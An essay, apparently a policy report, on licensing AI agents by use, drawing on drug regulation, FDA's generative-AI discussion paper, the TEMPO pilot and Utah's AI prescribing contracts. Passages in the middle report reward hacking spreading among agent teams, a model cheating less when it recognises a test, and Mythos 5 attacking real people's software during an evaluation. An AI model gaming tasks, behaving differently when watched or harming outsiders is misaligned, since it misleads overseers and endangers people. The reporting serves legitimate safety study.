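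Small changes can matter even within one task. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of each question. So on roughly one question in ten, these models could give the right answer but not reliably.

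The questions were derived from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in everyday office work. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An agent that reads only typed text may therefore do better, but the housing-benefit agent has to read photographed payslips. If its safety case rested on one attempt at each application, the regulator would know how often the agent can be right, but less about how reliably it will be right in use.

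People's real questions also often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, as Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. People also change how they phrase requests as they get used to a model. The evidence can therefore become outdated even when the agent, the task and the office stay the same. The researchers also recommend testing the foreseeable misuse of health AI, including what they call "off-label reliance".

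Some of the variation depends on who is harmed. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test general-purpose systems as if every user were a typical adult, then release them to everybody. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a suggestion most adults would have known to ignore. Williams and Scurrell add that the same rate of factual error does very different amounts of harm depending on what the user has authority to do. Similarly, the balance of benefit and harm varied for the invented heart drug even though its effect was constant. However, Williams and Scurrell's evidence is a collection of incidents, so it cannot establish how much more often children or older people are harmed.

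### Agents that work alongside other agents

Doctors ask what else a patient is taking because two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In the Quebec study, patients on eight or more drugs were over five times as likely to have an adverse event as those on one or two, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*. Interactions are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people who need eight drugs tend to be sicker.

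An agent's behaviour can change when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

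A safety test on a single agent would have missed nearly all of this. The problem is also worse than a drug interaction in one respect, because the agents carried the habit of cheating over to new tasks, whereas a drug interaction usually fades once the patient stops taking one of the drugs. Rejecting the teammate's cheat didn't help much either, so a caseworker who sends back a bad draft may not stop other agents from copying it. A regulator can't learn from experiments like these how often a team of agents in an ordinary office would start cheating in the first place.

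The invented housing-benefit licence specifies the agent's tools, its users and the number of caseworkers, but doesn't mention other agents. If the office later bought a second agent to chase missing documents, and the two could read each other's notes, the first would still comply with its licence even though it would be working in conditions it wasn't tested in.

### When an agent recognises the test

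An AI agent may work out that it is in a trial and behave differently, whereas a tablet has the same chemistry whether or not anyone is studying it. The people in drug trials do behave differently, which is one reason investigators hide who is on the drug.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's December findings. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own figure was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two organisations measured different things, so the figures do not show a trend.

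A model can also consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. It might have the same suspicion during real work, and then it would behave the same way in both settings. A regulator needs to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does, and there is much less evidence on that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model connected Mythos 5.2's internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

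In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added at the top of the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tried only the wording that had looked most telling in earlier tests, and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a regulator who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the announcement.

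A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is unreal. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test could make the same mistake in real use.

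Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either the newer models' training had improved or the models had become better at noticing evaluations. Both explanations fit the test results, but only improved training would make the models safer in a housing office.

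To reduce the problem, a regulator can require developers to run the same test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and report both results. It can also have the office slip test applications into its normal queue so that they look like routine work. Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity for signs that it has identified a task as a likely test, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough as the main defence. The Institute for Security and Technology would put less weight on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

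### The case for testing an agent once

Opponents of licensing by use can fairly say that a molecule is a poor model for a general agent, because an agent can adapt to cases it wasn't tested on. Pimavanserin cannot adjust to a patient who has Alzheimer's, but a capable agent can notice that an applicant drives a taxi at weekends, look up the rule on self-employment and pass the case to a person, even if nobody tested it on taxi drivers. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues contrast general models with an older kind of medical AI that can find lung cancer on a CT scan but not breast cancer on a mammogram. It made sense to test that software for its single task, but a general model may have hundreds or thousands of tasks, and testing each one separately would be impractical.

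The ethical-advice experiment found that good behaviour carried over to a quite different situation, and the scores of 96% to 98% on easy questions suggest broad competence. An agent's skill probably carries over to new uses better than a drug's benefit does, but a skilled agent can still act unsafely. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often carried out attacks even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

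A better objection is that some dangers hardly depend on the setting. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in a housing office as well as in a laboratory. A model that is easily fooled by instructions hidden in a document has that weakness wherever it reads documents. Testing for such dangers separately in 300 cities would waste time. The pimavanserin case offers some support for this objection, because the evidence of benefit, not the evidence on safety, failed to carry over to dementia.

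Still, the damage a shared weakness can do depends on the setting. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may send someone's rent money to a thief if it can reach the payment system, but may just write a foolish draft if it has access only to a draft field. The regulator could test for the weakness once, but would have to reassess the consequences whenever the agent's permissions changed.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would first test the base model for general knowledge and safety, and then test each product in ways that depend entirely on its use. A licensing regime could likewise keep one file on the model for every applicant to rely on, and require a shorter file for each use. The shorter file would cover other agents, local documents and the people who check the work.

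By the rule of three, an office with 600 applications a month would need five months of flawless results to show independently that its rate of wrongful refusals was below one in 1,000. If 300 cities each had to do this, they would need 900,000 applications between them. A second city that could rely on the first city's evidence for the agent's calculations might instead check 300 of its own applications. If all 300 were clean, that would rule out an error rate above about 1%. A sample of that size is enough to catch a serious local problem, such as a payslip format the agent cannot read, but too small to find a rare one.

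## Approval before the evidence is complete

The housing-benefit office would need to see 6,000 applications handled without error, which would take ten months, to rule out a fault that affects one applicant in 2,000. The regulator could require that evidence before approval, or let the agent start on condition that the office collects the evidence while the agent is in use. Drug regulators have approved some medicines early on similar terms since the 1990s. Many patients have benefited, but companies have often been slow to deliver the promised evidence.

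### Accelerated approval and its European counterpart

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval, the American route, to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when strict trial standards delayed new treatments for people with a fatal disease. A trial that has to count deaths can take years. The FDA therefore lets the firm begin with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function and how long they live. In cancer trials the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage.

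Some surrogates are reliable enough for ordinary approval. Lowering LDL cholesterol, for instance, is known to lower the risk of heart attacks. For accelerated approval, a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the disease must be serious and have few good treatments. The firm must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

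Kaltenboeck and colleagues stress that correlation between a surrogate and the outcome is not enough. The drug's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the patient, and in the CAST heart trial it did not.

The European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation since 2006. The European Medicines Agency must conclude that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, that the firm will probably be able to supply the missing evidence, that the medicine fills an unmet need, and that having it now is worth the risk of incomplete data. The authorisation comes with "specific obligations", such as finishing a named trial by a certain date. It lasts one year, and the firm must apply for renewal and report on its progress annually. Once the firm has met the obligations, it can move to a standard authorisation, which initially lasts five years.

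Blenrep, a GSK drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, went through both systems. American and European regulators approved it in August 2020, based on a trial with no comparison treatment. In November 2022 a confirmatory trial failed to show that the drug held back the disease longer than an existing treatment did. At FDA's request, GSK began withdrawing it in the United States that month. In Europe the agency recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the authorisation ended early the next year. The American process was faster only because GSK agreed to withdraw the drug.

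### How companies have kept their promises

Early approval has considerable benefits. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022 it had given 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 more years of life, an average of about three and a half months each. Merck says early approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

Companies have not always completed follow-up studies on time. Moore and Furberg (2014) examined 85 commitments to further study that came with the drugs FDA approved in 2008, by whatever route, and found that companies had fulfilled 26 of them after five years. The other 59 were not necessarily overdue, since deadlines vary. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general, covers accelerated approvals alone. FDA granted 278 of these from 1992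 to 2021. Confirmatory trials remained incomplete for 104, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

Companies can sell a drug while its trial is overdue. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

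Later figures are somewhat better. According to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, companies had confirmed the benefit for 60% of the uses that FDA approved early, trials were still running for 26%, and 14% had been removed from the label. Among the confirmed uses, the median time to full approval was 46 months up to 2014 and 34 months since then. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2023 can count as confirmed only if its trial finished quickly. The 14% is not in itself a sign of failure, because some drugs should turn out not to work if FDA accepts weaker evidence at the start. A regulator that never withdrew any would probably not be checking whether they worked.

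The more important issue is how long a drug stays on sale after the evidence no longer supports it. Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby. In that trial, 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Premature birth was a stand-in for the babies' health, which the confirmatory trial was supposed to measure. BioPharma Dive reports that the confirmatory trial finished in 2019, 64 months late. It included about 1,700 women and found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor made the babies healthier.

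FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the public hearing did not take place until October 2022. FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and about four years after the trial failed. Early approval had also damaged the trial. American doctors could already prescribe Makena, and few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the investigators recruited most of the participants in Russia and Ukraine. The manufacturer could then argue that the result did not apply to American women at higher risk.

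In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way when the agency grants accelerated approval. FDA can also set enrolment targets and milestones, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Companies must now report progress every six months instead of every year, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. FDA has since explained that a trial normally counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date.

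Some evidence suggests that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* describes an analysis of cancer drugs that lost an indication. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it had not begun. The companies that started early may have been better organised in other ways, but a trial that starts later will usually finish later.

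Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found that 24 confirmatory requirements were still overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. Tighter deadlines also cannot correct a poor initial decision. The HHS inspector general's report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* questioned three of 24 approvals. FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third drug's confirmatory trial is late.

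### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

FDA is now considering a similar bargain for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, speech or images in response to open-ended requests. On 18 August 2026 it published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance. On its web page, FDA states that it is proposing no change of policy and leaves open whether it has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses. Companies, doctors and the public had until 19 October to answer 26 questions. Formal rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and that the key guidance came years after FDA's 2021 action plan.

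FDA would judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four degrees of independence:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease;
- information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to go to an emergency department;
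- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

An AI agent that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than one that starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a suspected stroke, because a mistake in the stroke case can kill. Giving information can also be dangerous. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks as high risk, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), even if the software adds "talk to your doctor." The FDA may treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

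This is a sensible way to rank uses, and the housing-benefit agent would fit it quite well because it directs a caseworker towards a decision that can cost a family its rent. But Covington points out that FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, so a company can work out that its product is riskier than another and still not know what it has to prove.

FDA borrows its approach to testing from the way doctors qualify. Software that accepts any question can't be tested on every case, just as a medical student can't be examined on every case she might meet. A company would first run the finished product, rather than the language model inside it, through a large set of standard tests. Innolitics lists ten areas, including whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its task when a user tries to manipulate it, and gives consistent answers when the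 same question is worded differently. Agents would face an additional test of whether they plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible.

The next step, "clinical confirmation", would show how the product works with real or realistic patients. FDA suggests five methods, in rising order of rigour:

- running the software on past cases;
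- "shadow deployment", where it works alongside real care but nobody sees its output;
- sessions with actors playing patients;
- independent clinicians judging its work on real cases;
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The cheapest methods don't suit every agent. A developer can test the appointment-rescheduling agent by replaying old bookings, because the bookings are already fixed. In a conversation, the patient's replies depend on the software's output, so an old transcript is of little use for testing a new version. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) concludes that conversational devices will often need prospective studies with hundreds of participants.

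The FDA also asks what to compare the software with. The options, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, are a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, or whatever care the patient would get without the device, which may be none. The choice could determine whether the software passes. An AI therapist slightly worse than a good human one would fail against the panel but might easily pass against the care patients would otherwise get.

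The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through the FDA, is strongly in favour. A pre-release study tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers the product people actually use and can find failures that nobody thought to test for.

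Monitoring can find failures, but only after they have reached patients. The company can also release its product at once, while the regulator gets its evidence later, if at all. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has offered to accept data collected after release in place of data collected before it for other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the monitoring FDA has in mind may need new legal powers. FDA also would not be starting from a high standard of proof. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study in which only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had evidence on how patients fared.

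### The TEMPO pilot

FDA is already trying the exchange on a small scale. Its pilot programme, TEMPO, lets companies supply certain digital health devices before FDA has authorised them, but only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme for chronic illness that began in July 2026. FDA does this through "enforcement discretion", which means it gives the devices no formal permission but chooses not to enforce some of the rules that apply to them.

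According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. FDA may ask the company for performance goals, a plan to collect patient data, interim reports (every six months, for example) and a date by which it will apply for authorisation. Outside ACCESS, the company still needs authorisation before it can offer the device for that use. FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care. Manatt, a law firm, reports that care providers must also get "enhanced consent" from patients.

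Accelerated approval and TEMPO allow early release for nearly opposite reasons. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unproven drug because the alternative is so bad. A patient in TEMPO usually has other options, so the case for early release is that the device is unlikely to do much harm.

*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) listed four participants as of 21 August. Dexcom combines continuous glucose readings with AI advice for people with diabetes or at risk of it. Cadence helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. SonderMind has an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. Limbic's AI voice agent, Unpacked, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Cadence and Limbic use generative AI. The FDA announced Dexcom's selection in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) and stated there that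 it had not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work.

Limbic has published the most evidence. Innolitics describes a study in which 227 volunteers with low mood or similar worries each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

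These ratings are a surrogate endpoint, because they measure how skilful a session looks to an expert rather than whether anyone's depression lifted. The volunteers had also reported no risk of harming themselves. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, and one of its components looks for signs of danger so that a human can take over. On 2,626 messages, that component had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean no missed warnings and no false alarms. We can't tell from the score which error was more common, and for a suicidal patient a missed warning is much more dangerous than a false alarm. The safety argument therefore depends on the supervising clinician.

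TEMPO could supply the missing evidence on outcomes, though that evidence may not be conclusive. Depression often improves without treatment, so a record of patients getting better would not show that Unpacked helped them. FDA's list of what it may request includes a statistical analysis plan but not a comparison group.

### What makes a condition enforceable

A condition is easiest to enforce if the permission ends unless the company acts. Makena stayed on sale because FDA had to remove it and the manufacturer could resist. A European authorisation expires each year, so the company must apply to renew it. Conditions under TEMPO seem even easier to enforce, since FDA could presumably resume enforcing rules that still apply. An agent's first licence could likewise last twelve months and lapse if the company hasn't supplied the evidence by then.

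An expiry date only works if the regulator is willing to let the approval lapse, which becomes harder as people come to depend on the product. Switching off an agent is technically easier than recalling a drug, but if the housing-benefit office had let five of its eight caseworkers go, the regulator would have to choose between keeping an agent it doubts and leaving hundreds of families waiting for their rent money. The invented licence reduces this danger by requiring at least four trained caseworkers and a way to apply without the agent. It might be wise to require all eight during the conditional period.

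The developer also needs a reason to finish its trial. Under accelerated approval, a drug company can sell freely while its trial runs late, so delay may be profitable. If the regulator instead limited the agent to one city until the results came in, the developer would lose sales in the other 299 cities for each month of delay. Utah's prescribing pilots loosen supervision in steps for much the same reason. A regulator can also impose a cap more easily than it can withdraw an approval, because nobody loses a service they already have.

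The condition should be specific enough that both sides can tell whether the company has met it. "Monitor the agent's performance" is almost impossible to breach, so a better condition would be "By 31 October, report the error rate in 3,000 decisions, as judged by caseworkers who have not seen the agent's drafts." The regulator also has to be able to check the report, which is partly why FDA limits TEMPO to manufacturers that are based in the United States and keep their records where it can inspect them.

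The Makena trial ran short of American volunteers because the drug was already available, and an agent already in use can be hard to test for a similar reason. Once every application goes through the agent, the office no longer knows how often unaided caseworkers make mistakes. It could avoid this by randomly assigning half its applications to the agent and half to caseworkers alone. With 300 applications a month in each group, it would have its 3,000 agent-assisted decisions in ten months, two months before a one-year licence expired.

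Ten months is short for a confirmatory drug trial, which has taken a median of about three and a half years since 2012, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. But it can be a long time for an agent, because AI companies retire old models as they release new ones. If the developer retired the model behind release 3.1 in the eighth month, the office would have 2,400 decisions on an agent it could no longer use. The conditional licence should therefore require the developer to keep that version running until the comparison is finished.

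## Utah's staged permissions for AI that prescribes

Utah lets an AI agent do a job that the law reserves for doctors, for a limited time and under written conditions. Since December 2025, residents have been able to renew prescriptions by chatting with software from Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness have since made similar agreements with the state. These agreements are probably the closest existing example of licensing agents by use, although Utah insists that they are not approvals.

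### A waiver of named rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily set aside state rules that block an AI product if the agency in charge of those rules also signs the agreement. The office's contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but the parties signed it in October 2025.

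In Schedule A of the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce three sets of rules against Doctronic for 12 months: the ban on practising without a licence, as it applies to the AI; the rules on telehealth; and the rules on unprofessional conduct, as they apply to doctors who let their names be used for the AI's renewals. Other laws still apply, and a patient who is harmed can sue. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also works by leaving rules unenforced.

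The contract grants "regulatory mitigation only" and is not an endorsement or approval. Doctronic may use the waiver only for services in its own proposal, which forms Schedule B. This is stricter than the rule for drugs. A doctor may prescribe pimavanserin off-label for Alzheimer's, but if Doctronic's AI renewed a drug that wasn't on its list, the Division could treat that as practising medicine without a licence.

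Either side can end the contract at any time and for any reason, and it expires unless the office extends it. In theory, that makes the conditions easy to enforce. But the 12-month term was badly drafted. It began when the parties signed, and according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) the service went live only in mid-December, so Doctronic lost about seven weeks of its trial. In Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the year starts when the product becomes available to customers.

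A state cannot waive federal law, and some experts think Doctronic's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The company considers the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that company executives would not say whether they had approached the FDA. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)), so Utah provides the main oversight of the product.

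### How Doctronic's AI renews a prescription

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to her pharmacy.

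The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Schedule C lists 192 drugs it may renew, ranging from vitamin E to blood thinners, with no controlled substances among them. Cases can reach a human doctor in several ways:

- the software refers a case when the records conflict, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a complication;
- the patient can ask for a doctor at any point;
- the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

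Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often reviewing doctors agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient hospitalized with a bleed may not think to tell the company.

Like the invented housing-benefit licence, Utah's arrangement specifies a task, exclusions and supervision. But the contract has an important omission: it doesn't name the language model or a release number. Doctronic also proposes to train the AI on clinical outcomes. The doctors who review the first few hundred cases may therefore be judging different software from the version that later works alone.

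The evidence Doctronic cited in its proposal also came from a different use. In a study that the company's founders helped write, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewing a blood-pressure drug for the fourth year depends more on noticing what has changed since the last prescription. The study is weak evidence of how well the AI does that.

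### Three phases, and what 250 cases can show

Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The contract lists "benchmarks" for each phase, such as the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach.

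Sources also differ on what the 250 refers to. The signed text specifies 250 patients. In January, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reported 250 refills, while Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals for each category of medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and the state later changed it to 250 in each medication group. Each group now advances separately, with the office's approval.

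The difference matters because 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs is about 1.3 per drug. In practice, the common drugs would account for most of the prescriptions and many others would have none. One case without an error is almost no evidence that the AI handles a drug well, since an AI that got 95% of such cases wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting that one right.

Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the "groups", the change raises the total number of cases from 250 to 2,250. The five drugs against blood clots would then have about 50 cases each, but the more than 40 cardiovascular drugs would still have only about six each. The AI checks names, doses and allergies in the same way for every drug, so error-free results on cholesterol pills are some evidence about those steps for other drugs, but they don't show whether the AI asks a patient on a blood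 thinner the right questions about bleeding.

Legion Health's contract does have pass marks. Doctors must agree with its AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI can therefore pass the first stage with at most four disagreements, or 1.6%. The true rate could be higher. The rule of three works only when nothing has gone wrong, but the same reasoning gives a bound for four disagreements. It is the rate p at which four or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

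P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) = 0.05

Here P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ is the chance of exactly k disagreements, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 250 cases. The solution is p ≈ 3.6%, so an AI that barely passes could disagree with doctors on about 3.6% of requests, more than twice the observed rate.

The test can also err in either direction. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about one time in nine. The second stage is much more informative, because even nine disagreements in 1,000, the most that Legion's rule allows, would put an upper bound of about 1.6% on the true rate.

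### Legion's psychiatric drugs and Nolla's acne creams

Legion also has a much narrower task than Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes it as renewing maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects what Utah calls a "hard stop", such as suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

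Nolla's AI goes further than either by issuing first prescriptions. It may diagnose mild acne in adults and choose among a few creams and gels, including tretinoin and clindamycin. It may not prescribe pills, and it must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient.

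| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew 192 listed drugs (two since removed) | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
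| Pass mark for that stage | No figure in the signed contract | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |
| Next stage | Review of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Review of the next 1,000 requests afterwards, with over 99% agreement | Weekly review afterwards |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

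The AI with the most freedom has the lowest pass mark. The low mark is easier to justify because two good doctors may reasonably choose different acne creams, and the wrong cream usually does little lasting harm. Nolla also has to satisfy two doctors.

The requirement of no missed hard stops matters more for safety, but it is difficult to test in a small group. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant or should be excluded for some other reason. Even if the AI catches all ten, it could still miss as many as a quarter of such patients in the long run, because the other 90 provide no evidence of how well it catches them. The state could test this better by having actors pose as patients who should be turned away. According to the state's FAQ, independent firms stress-test the guardrails.

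### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the request. They complained that they learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop the drug, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

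The state refused the next day. The directors of the two agencies replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting.

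The reply about supervision was a reasonable answer to the request for immediate suspension. But the board's main argument was about renewals that no doctor has assessed. Phase one has no such renewals, so the reply did not address that argument. The American College of Physicians made the same objection to the later phases in June, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become occasional after the first cases.

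The board did win some substantial changes. Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed taking flecainide off the list, citing concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. Flecainide is one of the two drugs that increased deaths among heart-attack survivors in the CAST trial. An AI working from pharmacy data and a patient's own account might not learn of a recent heart attack. Under the original count, Doctronic might have reached phase two without a single flecainide case. The state has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

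For three anti-clotting drugs, the office proposed questions about bruising, bleeding and planned operations before each renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and current lab results. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service disclaiming liability for malpractice, and to stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200. Nolla's contract has banned such disclaimers from the start.

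The hardest question in the memorandum was whether the AI should have to see the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. However, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people the service might help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it record why patients decline.

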